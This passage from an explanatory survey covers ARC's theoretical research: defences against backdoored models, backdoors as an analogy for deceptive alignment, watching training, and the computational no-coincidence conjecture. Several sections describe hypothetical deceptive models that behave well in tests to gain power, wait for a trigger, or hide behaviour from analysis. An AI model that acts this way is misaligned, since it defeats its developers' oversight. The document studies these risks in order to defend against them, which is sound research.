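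Obfuscation may not work in every useful class of functions. The paper leaves open whether anyone can efficiently defend circuits of logarithmic depth, in which each input passes through only a few layers of gates, against backdoors. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, these circuits cannot be learned efficiently, so a defence would have to use something other than learning.

### Checking how a decision tree reaches its answer

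A decision tree tests one input bit at a time, branching left or right until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, a defender can protect these trees by counting the different bits tested on the way to the leaf and treating a large count as a sign of a possible backdoor.

Suppose the tree tests $k$ different bits on the way to a leaf. A random input reaches that leaf with probability $2^{-k}$. Now let the trigger reach a leaf at depth $k$ in $f$ and at depth $k^*$ in $f^*$. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches both of these leaves, and reaching both fixes at most $k+k^*$ bits. Therefore

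$$2^{-(k+k^*)}\le\varepsilon,$$

and if $\varepsilon$ is tiny, at least one of the leaves must be deep. The trigger is random and $f$ has only polynomially many leaves, so it is unlikely to reach a very deep one in $f$. The deep leaf is therefore probably in $f^*$.

For example, if the tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the defender aims for 99 per cent confidence, the defender rejects any input on which the tree tests 17 or more different bits. This works if $\varepsilon$ is less than one in ten billion. The defender runs the tree once, on that input, whereas a learner would need many examples.

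Christiano and colleagues call such a defence "mechanistic", because it uses how the function reaches its answer. It is a small working example of what ARC wants from explanations, but it may be hard to extend to other functions. One natural idea for circuits is to check whether the given input sends an unusual combination of values into any gate. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this. The clean function is $x_n x_{n-1}$, where multiplication means AND, and the backdoored one is equivalent to

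$$x_1x_2\cdots x_{n-1}\ \text{OR}\ x_nx_{n-1}.$$

They disagree only when the last bit is 0 and all the others are 1. In the version above, the part $x_1x_2\cdots x_{n-1}$ is almost never 1, so the trigger stands out. But Read rearranged the formula so that, on random inputs, every gate receives every combination of values at least an eighth of the time, and no gate looks unusual on the trigger. A defender might have to rewrite the formula before looking for anything unusual.

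### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues try to make backdoors harmless without detecting them. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. For example, a program might add and subtract numbers modulo 100 but give wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of its inputs. To add 40 and 25, a user can choose a random number, such as 63, and use the program to compute $40+63$, which is 3 modulo 100, and $25-63$, which is 62. The user then has the program add 3 and 62, which gives 65. Each of the three calls has about a 15 per cent chance of being wrong, so all three are right more than half the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer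 makes an error very unlikely, without anyone having to find out where the program goes wrong.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods work for some machine-learning tasks. If the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, their procedure can clean the model's answer to any particular question. For a class of Boolean functions that includes shallow decision trees, it can produce a whole clean model. The procedure runs the suspect model without reading its weights, so obfuscating the weights doesn't help the attacker. They require the cleaned answers to be accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor.

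They also let the attacker choose the input, which ARC's game does not. But they assume that the distribution and the correct answers come from nature, while ARC lets the attacker choose both. The correct answers must also have a simple structure that the defender knows about, and nobody has shown that a language model's tasks have such a structure. The researchers regard their theorems as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work on real models.

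An older defence adds random noise to the input and averages the model's answers. The 2022 backdoor paper proves that this defence can neutralize small changes to an input if the correct answers vary smoothly. The defence may fail if the attacker can make larger changes, or can corrupt the model's answers on all the inputs near a chosen target. The 2024 methods avoid the second problem by querying the model across the whole input distribution.

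### How far backdoors resemble deceptive alignment

ARC studied backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment. In the analogy, $f$ is a cooperative model, $f^*$ is a deceptive one, $D$ is the training distribution, and $x^*$ is an input on which the deceptive model acts against its developers. In a talk on the same work, *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) said the motivation was that current training methods produce good average behaviour but give no worst-case guarantees.

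The theorem about unlimited computation shows that a defence exists when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$. A deceptive model would probably meet this condition, because misbehaviour frequent enough to make $\varepsilon$ large would appear during training, which would remove it. But the proof depends on a random trigger, whereas a deceptive model would choose its moment by reasoning about whether it was in training. ARC also points out that a newly trained copy might become deceptive for the same reasons as the original, which would make a vote among several such copies worthless.

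A mechanistic defence might transfer better. If it could identify the part of the model that detects whether the model is in training, it would not depend on the trigger being random. However, ARC had few examples of mechanistic defences for any kind of function.

The analogy also treats training as an adversary, but ARC considers it unlikely that ordinary gradient descent would produce anything as precise as its iO construction. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) supports the related claim that attackers who can only corrupt the training data cannot install backdoors that go beyond what polynomial-size networks can learn. Cryptographically protected backdoors are installed in other ways, such as by writing them directly into the weights.

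This offers some reassurance about deliberate obfuscation, but a backdoor that a network can learn may still be hard to detect. Most trained networks are already hard for researchers to understand, so ARC treats obfuscation as a possible practical problem. A capable model could also use cryptography without any help from gradient descent, as in Christiano's example of a model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048.

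### Watching training

In ARC's iO construction, the attacker uses a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily detect the trigger. A developer who trains a model can record the whole training process, and that record might help in the same way. In 2024, ARC suggested studying a version of the game in which the defender sees a record of the attacker's computation, but said only that this might make defence feasible.

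By 2026, obfuscation had become central to the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) agenda. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer says that if someone could apply indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) to a model's weights, analysing the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC's way around this is to monitor training and record each new structure as it appears in the weights. Winer says ARC believes such monitoring is necessary for any method that has to withstand an adversary.

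Whenever the model learned a fact, ARC would add it to the information its estimator uses. Suppose a model learns something no human knows, that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better but destroy the ozone layer. If the model planned to exploit this, an estimator that also knew it could include the damage when estimating the risk of catastrophe. Winer says cryptographic arguments suggest that nobody could extract all such facts from the finished model, but that extracting them during training seems likely to be possible. He accepts that this is very loosely like training a second model that is known to be honest.

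He also sees a connection between watching training and finding a short description of the trained network, though ARC does not fully understand it. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, had no training data, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce its weights. This description is short but very slow to use, because it means repeating the whole training run. ARC would need descriptions it can use faster, even if they are longer.

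No one has yet proved that a record of training makes defence efficient. The 2022 white-box result shows that the record would have to be complete, because the malicious company follows the training algorithm exactly and tampers only with the random numbers. An observer who started watching after the company had drawn them would see nothing wrong. A developer who draws its own random numbers avoids this particular attack.

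A theorist who had left ARC objected in 2025 that an AI company might start from a base model it had finished training a year or more earlier, rather than from random weights. ARC's observers would then have missed most of the model's learning. As he understood it, ARC accepted that this could be fatal to its plans, and that it might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch. He thought this would be expensive because training the base model probably still used most of the total computation.

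## The no-coincidence conjecture and its reception in academic theory (2025–2026)

ARC bases its plans on the assumption that every surprising fact about a network has an explanation. In February 2025, it turned part of this assumption into a precise conjecture about circuits so that other researchers could try to prove or refute it.

### Coincidences that need a reason

Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, argues that mathematicians judge an unproved statement, such as that the digits of π are evenly spread, mainly by whether a reason is likely to exist. If 3 made up 11 per cent of the digits, there would have to be a reason, and mathematicians see no sign of one. Any such reason would also have to be consistent with the first million digits looking normal.

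ARC's no-coincidence principle is that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason, though the reason doesn't have to be a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave 1. Mathematicians understand roughly why, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the unproved Riemann hypothesis.

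Gowers applies the principle only to sufficiently natural statements, and sets out criteria for naturalness. Without such a limit, anyone could find a counterexample by searching through billions of arbitrary patterns for one that holds by chance. In *Opinion 90*, the mathematician Doron Zeilberger describes the idea that every coincidence must have a reason as an unprovable belief that most mathematicians take for granted. ARC wanted a version that could at least be true or false.

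### The conjecture

Eric Neyman set out the Alignment Research Center's version in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate turns different inputs into different outputs, so the whole circuit can run backwards. A circuit $C$ with $3n$ input bits and $3n$ output bits has property $P$ if no input that ends in $n$ zeros produces an output that ends in $n$ zeros.

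To get a random circuit, stack $n^2$ layers of $n$ gates each. Every gate acts on three bits and is a random choice from the $8!=40{,}320$ reversible gates of that size, and the wiring between layers is random too. Researchers conjecture that deep random circuits of this kind are practically indistinguishable from random permutations of their inputs. If so, each of the $2^{2n}$ inputs ending in $n$ zeros has a chance of about $2^{-n}$ of producing an output that also does. The expected number of such hits is $2^{2n}\times2^{-n}=2^n$, and the chance of no hits at all is roughly

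$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n=20$, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros, and about a million of them should give a hit. The chance that none do is about $2^{-1{,}500{,}000}$. Each of these circuits can be written down in at most about 230,000 bits, so there are at most about $2^{230{,}000}$ of them. If luck were the only way to get property $P$, we would expect none of them to have it.

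Some circuits do have it, however. A circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones, so it never gives a hit. This circuit has an obvious structure that explains why. ARC conjectures that every circuit with property $P$ has some structure that a short text can point out. Formally, there is a polynomial-time program $V$, the verifier, which reads a circuit $C$ and an advice string $\pi$, such that:

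- for every circuit with property $P$, some $\pi$ of polynomial length makes $V$ accept;
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no $\pi$ makes $V$ accept.

ARC expects that advice not much longer than the circuit itself would be enough.

Two earlier versions of the conjecture failed. In the first, the surprising property was that a circuit with a one-bit output always outputs 1. A verifier needs no advice to check this, because it can run the circuit on 20 random inputs and accept if every output is 1. A random function would pass that test about once in a million times. Many natural kinds of random circuits are also constant, so always outputting 1 is not surprising. ARC then tried circuits that map $2n$ bits to $n$ bits and never output all zeros. Sampling no longer helps, since finding an all-zero output could take about $2^n$ tries, but ordinary random circuits still don't behave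 like random functions. Random reversible circuits seem to avoid both problems.

Before turning to circuits, ARC studied random graphs with far more triangles than expected. The no-coincidence principle held for these graphs, but for reasons ARC found uninteresting. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to longer polygons and to permanents, and ARC concluded that these settings were too simple to test the principle.

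### Why the verifier may be wrong

The verifier must accept every circuit with property $P$, but it may also accept some without it. For example, some circuits pass their first $n$ bits through unchanged and scramble the other $2n$ separately. The first $n$ bits then don't affect whether there is a hit, so only $2^n$ different cases remain, each with a $2^{-n}$ chance of a hit. About $1/e$ of these circuits, or 37 per cent, have no hits and so have property $P$ by chance. The only structure the advice can describe is the unchanged bits, so a verifier that accepts this as a reason will also accept the other 63 per cent. The conjecture allows this because random circuits almost never leave a third of their bits unchanged.

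Without its allowance for errors, the conjecture would be much less plausible, because it would imply that NP = coNP. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a polynomial-time program can check, and in coNP if every "no" answer has one. A single input that produces a hit is enough to certify that a circuit lacks property $P$. Certifying that a circuit has property $P$ is as hard as certifying that an arbitrary circuit never outputs 1.

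This is because any circuit $D$ with $n$ input bits and one output bit can be turned into a reversible circuit on three blocks of $n$ bits, $x$, $y$ and $z$, which changes nothing if $D(x)=1$ and flips every bit of $z$ if $D(x)=0$. If $z$ starts as all zeros, it ends as all zeros exactly when $D(x)=1$, so the new circuit has property $P$ if and only if $D$ never outputs 1. (A footnote in Neyman's post has this the wrong way round.) If a verifier could accept all the circuits with property $P$ and no others, then NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists, including those at ARC, believe is false.

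ARC's verifier has an easier task, since it only has to detect something unusual enough that it *might* lead to property $P$. For instance, it could accept any circuit with very unusual proportions of gate types. In the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, readers asked where the 99 per cent came from. Neyman called it a lazy way to avoid deciding how the error rate should depend on the size of the circuit. He suspected that the conjecture would still hold if the verifier could err on only an exponentially small share of circuits.

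An outside contributor pursued this question in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, which proves that with a further assumption the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. Hilton pointed out that the strongest form of that assumption would again imply NP = coNP. If the verifier's running time grew only in proportion to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate, one could set $\varepsilon$ below one over the total number of circuits, leaving no room for error, and the verifier would still run in polynomial time. Hilton had no view on whether the assumption was plausible, but he doubted that anyone could easily prove the two statements equivalent.

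### Attempts to refute it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and change its research direction, if the no-coincidence conjecture were disproved. If the disproof only exploited an accident of the wording, ARC would look for a better statement of the conjecture instead.

A proof of the conjecture would tell ARC less, because it would establish that advice exists without giving a way to find it. The advice might also satisfy the verifier without describing the circuit's structure in any natural way. ARC doubts that the conjecture can be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because it may be impossible to rule out that some circuit has property $P$ by luck. ARC thinks finding a particular verifier that probably works is more realistic.

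Disproving the conjecture would also be difficult. One reader noted that a counterexample would be an infinite family of circuits with property $P$ that lack short advice. But a proof that they all have the property would have a fixed length, so the proof itself could serve as the advice. Neyman replied that this rules out only counterexamples someone can exhibit. A theorist might still prove that every verifier misses some circuit without identifying the circuit.

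Another reader argued that the general principle is almost certainly false, because some mathematical patterns hold for an extremely long time before breaking, and some true statements have only astronomically long proofs. ARC answered that a reason can be a heuristic argument, and that its verifier doesn't have to check proofs. The reader was not persuaded. They replied that any formal system of heuristic arguments would have its own blind spots, and that most truths about simple programs seem to have no explanation other than the result of running them. For example, there may be no reason why an arbitrary program hasn't stopped after 15,000 steps.

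Hilton answered by counting how many statements someone could have chosen. Ten bits can specify 1,024 statements. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being true, about ten will be true, and there need not be a reason for any of them. Property $P$ is different because it is too improbable to happen by chance even once among all the circuits. This is a good defence of the formal conjecture, but it narrows the claim to one property of one kind of circuit, and ARC would need something like it for trained networks.

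The attempts in *refuting NCP*, a set of informal notes by awestover, failed to meet the same requirement. One idea used random logical formulas that are nearly always satisfiable, with unsatisfiability as the rare property. Proofs that random formulas are unsatisfiable are often exponentially long, which made them a promising source of counterexamples. Hilton objected that the property was not rare enough, because a few unsatisfiable formulas would occur by chance and the principle doesn't require a reason for those. The notes end without a refutation, though awestover thought that the principle should hold for many compressible systems "for 'dumb reasons'" and fail in general.

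A reader also asked why a circuit chosen at random from all those with property $P$ should have a short explanation. Neyman reported that ARC had generated small circuits this way and that their structure made it immediately obvious why they had the property. This is weak evidence about large circuits, though, because small ones have little room for structure that is hard to notice.

The informal principle has an awkward case in the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions, such as

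$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The Hadamard conjecture is that a Hadamard matrix exists for every size that is a multiple of 4. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but a theorist who had left ARC wrote in 2025 that he and his colleagues could find no simple argument for it. ARC was therefore more or less committed to believing that the conjecture is either false or has a simple explanation nobody has found. He called this an awkward belief to build an alignment agenda on. He also wasn't convinced that some proved results, such as Jacobi's theorem on sums of four squares, have explanations as simple as their statements.

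The presumption of independence does badly here. Two random rows of length 100 agree in exactly half their positions about 8 per cent of the time. A table with 100 rows has 4,950 pairs of rows, and there are $2^{10{,}000}$ possible tables, so treating the pairs as independent gives an expected number of

$$2^{10{,}000}\times0.08^{4{,}950}\approx2^{-8{,}000}.$$

Yet Hadamard matrices of size 100 exist. Mathematicians have constructions that explain this and infinitely many other sizes, but no known argument covers every multiple of 4. This gap does not directly threaten the formal conjecture, because any Hadamard matrix is itself a short certificate that one of its size exists.

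### A version for neural networks

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, has done the most to bring the conjecture to an academic audience. He is known mainly for his work on quantum computing and spent two years on leave at OpenAI. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, he restates the question for a neural network that takes in $2n$ bits and outputs $n$ numbers. Either its weights are random, or every input produces at least one positive number. An output with no positive numbers represents the disaster that developers want to rule out. Christiano conjectured that whenever the second case holds, a short certificate can distinguish it from the first with, say, 99 per cent confidence.

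This question makes sense only if random networks behave like random functions. Each output number would then be negative half the time, an input would produce all negatives with probability $2^{-n}$, and the calculation would be the same as for circuits. But many random networks give nearly the same output whatever the input. If that output contains at least one positive number, as it almost always will, no input produces all negatives and there is nothing to explain.

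Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out which networks avoid this problem. It depends on the activation function $\sigma$, the simple non-linear step that each unit applies. Take two different inputs and let $k$ be the correlation between the values they produce at one layer. In a very wide network whose weights keep the size of the values steady, the correlation at the next layer is

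$$\mathcal C(k)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z_1)\,\sigma(z_2)]}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]},$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are standard normal variables with correlation $k$. They show that this equals $c_0+c_1k+c_2k^2+\cdots$, where no coefficient is negative and the coefficients add up to 1. The first one, $c_0$, is zero exactly when $\sigma$ averages to zero over a standard normal input.

If $c_0$ is zero and $\sigma$ is not linear, some of the weight falls on $k^2$ or higher powers, which are smaller than $k$, so the correlation shrinks at every layer and approaches zero. If $c_0$ is positive, even unrelated inputs become correlated. ReLU, $\max(0,z)$, has $c_0=1/\pi$. It gives uncorrelated inputs a correlation of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and the correlation keeps rising towards 1. Subtracting $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ from ReLU makes its average zero, and a correlation of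 0.5 then falls to 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two. Tanh already has an average of zero, so it needs no adjustment.

The result relies on an approximation that ignores some effects of finite width, and for most activation functions the network must be exponentially wider than it is deep. Aaronson describes the result as pairwise independence, meaning that any two outputs are nearly unrelated. Even exact pairwise independence guarantees only that the chance of avoiding the disaster is at most about $2^{-n}$, or one in a million for $n=20$. The far smaller figure of $e^{-2^n}$ requires all the outputs to behave as jointly independent.

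Aaronson says that he and Dunbar have not answered Christiano's question but have made it possible to ask it properly about random networks. He is sceptical of the conjecture. When a network has the unlikely property, he thinks the default may be that it does so for some "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". His view and ARC's opposing one are both intuitions, but he likes that the question has an answer and thinks the answer would reveal something about the prospects for interpretability.

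Dunbar and Aaronson suggest that if the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits can be common and we should expect them inside AI models. A disproof would not show this, because the conjecture is false as long as every verifier misses some circuits, and training might never produce those circuits. Trained networks, unlike random circuits, also learn from data. Neyman's post gives low training loss as the surprising fact that ARC wants to explain in a real model, and the explanation would have to include what the model has learned, such as that "Obama" usually follows "Barack".

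Aaronson has also worked on a question from Neyman about ARC's plan to watch training. Let $x$ be the training data and random choices, about $n^2$ bits, and let $f(x)$ be the trained model, with only $n$ bits. Some properties of the model may be easy to compute from $x$ but hard to compute from $f(x)$ alone. Neyman asked whether there is always a digest of $x$, about as long as the model, that is easy to compute and works as well as $x$ for computing such properties.

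Aaronson's possible counterexample uses the mathematics behind RSA encryption. Let $f(x)$ be the remainder when $b^x$ is divided by $N$, a product of two large primes, and let the properties be the remainders of $c^x$ for other powers $c$ of $b$. These are easy to compute from $x$. A short digest also exists, because the remainders repeat. For example, when $N=15$, they repeat every 8 steps, so the digest of $x=11$ is 3, and $8^{11}$ and $8^3$ both leave a remainder of 2. But for large $N$, finding the length of the cycle seems to require factoring $N$, which nobody can do efficiently on an ordinary computer.

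Geoffroy Couteau, a reader of Aaronson's blog, suggested another counterexample, based on encryption that might withstand quantum computers. Aaronson liked it but worried that it required someone to create a secret key in advance and withhold it, which has no clear equivalent in training a model. If such a counterexample holds, watching training might still help, but ARC could not always compress its observations into a record no longer than the model.

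### How far theorists have taken it up

In 2022 Christiano and colleagues hoped that formalizing heuristic arguments could, in the best case, open a field comparable to the one that grew out of formalizing proof. They had few predecessors, though they later named an essay by Terence Tao, who used the presumption of independence to justify a conjecture in number theory, and work by Boaz Barak on estimates that would look reasonable to many kinds of observer.

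Little work has built on the 2025 conjecture so far. The clearest independent results are Dunbar and Aaronson's theorem, which lays groundwork for asking the question about neural networks, and the amplification theorem, which depends on an unproved assumption. Neither settles any case of the conjecture. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) sets Gowers's account of mathematics against theorems from complexity theory about how hard proofs are to find, but it appeared before ARC's conjecture. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), on the estimation problem that ARC took up next, cites Dunbar and Aaronson but does not extend their work.

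Even this record depends heavily on one academic, Aaronson, who has ties to the field. A three-year grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds his alignment group, and Neyman is his friend and collaborator. Aaronson has spoken about alignment to theorists and physicists, including in *AI Safety and Theoretical Computer Science* (2024), an online seminar at Rutgers University. His blog has advertised ARC's visiting researcher positions.

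Disagreement with the conjecture may be one reason for its lack of uptake. Neyman, who had discussed it with a few professors, said that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false. He had expected complexity theorists to find it deep, partly because he knew of no earlier weakening of NP = coNP like it. Theorists also have no obvious way to refute the conjecture and may never be able to prove it. Its link to AI is loose, and one reader said ARC should show that the abstract conjecture implies the concrete result ARC wants about neural networks.

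Aaronson's broader reason is that progress in alignment has been almost entirely empirical. After several years, he still had a collection of separate problems but no systematic answer to what theorists can contribute. He would like his group to be a "theory consulting shop" for alignment researchers and has publicly asked them to send him problems.

Complexity theorists interested in alignment also have other options. In August 2025, *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (Irving, 2025) listed bringing in complexity theorists as part of a core theme of a new £15 million government fund. The fund later grew to £27 million, and according to the institute, the first round drew more than 800 applications and produced 60 grants. The institute's *Computational Complexity Theory* presents the subject as a source of guarantees for scalable oversight, in which people or weaker AI systems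 supervise stronger ones. One method is debate, where AI systems argue and a weaker judge decides. Theorists who work on debate have much more to build on than those who work on ARC's conjecture, because they can start from well-known theorems about how a weak verifier can check the claims of a powerful prover.

ARC has moved towards problems that academics can solve piece by piece. Michael Winer, writing for ARC in June 2026, still counts the no-coincidence principle among the oldest parts of the agenda, but he describes the search for structure as a set of half-baked ideas. ARC's best guess is that advice should take the form of compression. If only one set of weights in $2^k$ has some strange property, one can save about $k$ bits in specifying such a set by naming the property and giving the set's position in a list of all the sets that have it. A strange network therefore always has a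 shorter description, but as with AlphaZero, using that description may be far too slow, since it could require searching through every possible network.

Winer says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure to find good small examples would be "a huge red flag". He wants to share out the estimator problems among academics, who can work on them without accepting the no-coincidence principle because they can check whether an estimator is more accurate than sampling.

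## What researchers say about doing the work (2022–2026)

The Alignment Research Center's blog credits at least ten people, but only a few have written publicly about what the research was like to do. The main accounts come from David Matolcsi, Michael Winer, Eric Neyman and the physicist who visited for two weeks in late 2025. Matolcsi left because he no longer believed the plan would work, and published his account afterwards. The other three were enthusiastic, and each invited readers to apply for a job. A point that Matolcsi and Winer both make is therefore unlikely to reflect only his disillusionment or Winer's interest in recruiting.

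### Trying to explain the plan

Shortly after joining ARC in October 2023, Matolcsi noticed that it had not written down many of the questions it was working on, and he volunteered to do it. He started several drafts but never published one while he worked there. Paul Christiano and Mark Xu understood the plan best, and he wanted to wait until he could describe it as they would, but he never got that far. After he left in January 2025, he saw no reason to wait longer, since his memory of the details would only get worse. He takes a large part of the blame for how little ARC had told the public about its agenda. ARC supported him in writing *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, although most of it is critical.

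Winer had the same trouble during a week at ARC in 2023, which he describes in *AI Chased Me From Academia* (2026). He was then a doctoral student in physics at the University of Maryland (Winer, *Curriculum Vitae*). His project was to approximate the permanent of a Wishart matrix, which is a table of the inner products of random vectors. ARC was using permanents to test ways of combining heuristic arguments, so the project fit its agenda. But Winer embarrassed himself when he tried to explain the project's connection to AI safety. Asking the employees didn't help. He understood the connection when he asked Christiano, but no longer understood it once Christiano had left the room. He says ARC in 2023 depended on one man's vision, and that everyone else's understanding of it was "brittle", his own most of all.

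Matolcsi compared the project to building a bridge across the Atlantic. The people doing experiments and mathematics were laying bricks in Liverpool by studying vaguely related questions in tiny networks, while the conceptual researchers were laying the road in New York by working out how to use heuristic explanations when nobody knew what one would look like. His colleagues were less pessimistic about the gap between these efforts. He also said that most of the daily work resembled ordinary interpretability research. He used to tell people in AI safety that ARC was basically doing interpretability in a more principled way that he hoped would be easier to scale up and automate.

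### Where explanation stops

Most of Matolcsi's first post is about facts that a network has simply learned. If you type "Barack" into GPT-2, an early language model, it continues with "Obama". It learned this because "Obama" usually followed "Barack" in the training data, and someone studying the network has nothing more to explain. The pattern in the data has its own causes, including the 2008 election, the economic conditions that led to it, and so on back to the Big Bang, but none of those are inside GPT-2. ARC called a learned fact of this kind an empirical regularity.

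ARC hoped to find an explanation for whatever a network does, so it had to allow for exceptions of this kind. But suppose a model has behaved well on every test in which the prompt asked it to. Someone could call that an empirical regularity too, and then the explanation would not tell the developers whether the model was behaving well in order to deceive them. Matolcsi could not see how ARC would decide which exceptions to allow. He noticed that discussions of the hardest questions at ARC tended to end with an agreement to come back to them once someone had solved the problem of empirical regularities. He came to think that this problem was central to the agenda, that ARC was avoiding it because nobody was making progress on it, and that it was where the project would most likely fail.

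### The search that rediscovers gravity

ARC wanted a loss function, a numerical score for how good an explanation is that would also reflect how important each fact is to explain. A search program would improve the explanation while the model trained, using a fixed percentage of the model's training compute. It would find the easiest and most important parts first. ARC hoped that by the time it had used up that compute, the search would have explained everything in the model that could hide deception.

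Matolcsi used the term "capacity allocation" for the problem of directing this effort. The language of explanations would have to treat "Obama follows Barack" more or less as an axiom, so that the search wasted no effort on it. The language would also have to make it easy to break "the model behaves well in tests" down into "the model wants power" and "behaving well in tests helps it get power", if the model was actually reasoning that way. He knew of no good plan for constructing such a language and doubted that anyone could construct one.

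He gives the example of a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and uses both facts, but has no theory that connects them. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them. If such explanations score higher, the search may use up its computing power working out Newton's theory, which the model itself hasn't learned. There are endless such connections, so the search could need far more computing power than the training did and still never reach the facts about deception.

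Limiting the search to the model's thinking would require separating that thinking from the model's knowledge of the world, and Matolcsi doubted that anyone could do this cleanly. Developers might also need an explanation of some of the model's beliefs about the world, such as how likely it thinks it is to see a signal to start a coup. And the model may not understand much of its own thinking, just as people cannot explain much of their own psychology. The search would have to stick to what the model itself understands, and Matolcsi worried that this treats the model too much like a person. ARC was then studying small networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list, and he thought it made no sense to ask what such a network understands.

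Xu replied in 2025 that one could raise the same objection to training itself. A language model doesn't have room to store "apples fall down", "pears fall down" and every similar fact separately, so it has to learn something more general about falling. It also has to memorize that "Obama" follows "Barack". Nobody specifies which facts it should derive and which it should memorize. Gradient descent produces a workable division by reducing the loss. Xu hoped for a score that would do the same for explanations, so that an explanation would treat a fact as basic only to the extent that training had. A deceptively aligned model deceives people as a means to something else, so training would not have stored "act deceptively" as a basic fact, and the explanation could not treat it as one either.

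Matolcsi remained unconvinced. He was not very surprised that training divides up a model's capacity sensibly, since training favours simple models that fit the data. But simplicity does not rule out scheming. An explanation has to cover the scheming, even though scheming does nothing for the model's performance, and ignore everything else that does nothing for performance. He had no idea what kind of score would achieve both.

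The comparison with training shows that a single score can divide up capacity without anyone specifying how, but not that the division would be the one safety requires.

### Christiano's answer in 2026

Christiano returned to the discussion in 2026 and said Matolcsi had taken a risk in describing ARC's position, because ARC "didn't really have a clear view in 2025". ARC had expected to treat even some logical facts, such as "a queen is worth nine pawns", as regularities with no explanation. Christiano found this scary because, if the value of a queen can have no explanation, it is hard to say why the same can't be true of "the model tells the truth".

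He now thinks ARC has to explain everything in a purely computational system, and that empirical regularities play a role only when data comes from an unknown source. Suppose a chess model is 96.2 per cent less likely to beat a particular opponent once it has lost its queen. Both players are programs, so ARC should be able to derive that figure by analysing them, and more accurately than someone who plays a batch of games and counts the wins.

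The new plan uses a family of estimators

$$\mathbb{G}_m(X\mid\pi),$$

where $X$ is the quantity to estimate, $\pi$ the explanation and $m$ the amount of computation allowed. If $X$ is random, as with a network whose weights nobody has trained, $\pi$ can be empty. For a trained network, $\pi$ is the single explanation, about as large as the network, that ARC now hopes to build during training. A very specific question, which takes $n$ bits to state, might need another $n$ bits of explanation.

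The network still has many unimportant details, but under this plan they no longer take up space in $\pi$. The estimator handles them instead, and gets more of them right as $m$ increases. Christiano concludes that ARC doesn't need anything like capacity allocation here.

This position is clearer than the one Matolcsi criticized, but riskier, because if ARC can't explain how a network plays chess, it can no longer say that the behaviour was an empirical regularity all along. Christiano accepts that the agenda now looks much more ambitious, with more of the difficulty in its early steps. He has described what the explanation should do, but nobody has yet produced one for a large trained network.

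### Facts about the world

The "Barack Obama" problem remains for any model that has learned from real data. In 2025, Jacob Hilton defended ARC's work by pointing to its intermediate goal, a framework for heuristic arguments. Matolcsi later asked him for a version of that goal that would avoid empirical regularities and still have many uses.

Hilton conceded that no realistic application could avoid empirical regularities. He set aside one possible exception, low probability estimation with a formally defined catastrophe and inputs, because the model would still have learned from real data. ARC would therefore have to explain only what bears on the catastrophe and leave out much of what determines the model's loss. Even that explanation might involve empirical regularities. He also reasoned that a method has limited value if it works only for formally defined inputs and events.

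The problem seemed to him no harder than finding heuristic explanations, and he expected it to become much more concrete once ARC had a notion of explanation. But he had come to think it was worth working on both problems at once. He also agreed with Matolcsi that explaining everything in a network sounded incredibly daunting. He thought ARC's top priority should be to find concrete points of disagreement and test them.

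Another reader wondered whether ARC could make the whole question formal by using a generative network to produce realistic inputs from random noise. Matolcsi answered that this only moves the problem to the generator, which ARC would then have to explain because it has learned from real data.

In 2026 Christiano proposed learning facts about the data first, taking them as given, and then explaining the network's behaviour mechanistically. This raises a question of capacity, because ARC has to decide which facts to learn. He would learn whatever is needed to predict the model's loss. The model itself learns through gradient descent, which reduces that loss, so he expects these facts to cover at least everything the model could have learned.

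Christiano would also prefer simple facts about the data to complicated ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, and the model represents it with a tiny set of parameters. "The model always behaves well when we ask it to" is about as complicated as the model itself. It could be a fact about the data if, for example, someone had drawn the inputs at random and discarded those on which this model misbehaved, but no sensible learning system would adopt that hypothesis. Sometimes there is nothing simpler to find, as when the data are the values of a random function and can only be listed. Christiano thinks a model has to do interesting internal work, such as planning, before it can be misaligned, and that its behaviour will then follow from a smaller set of facts about the data.

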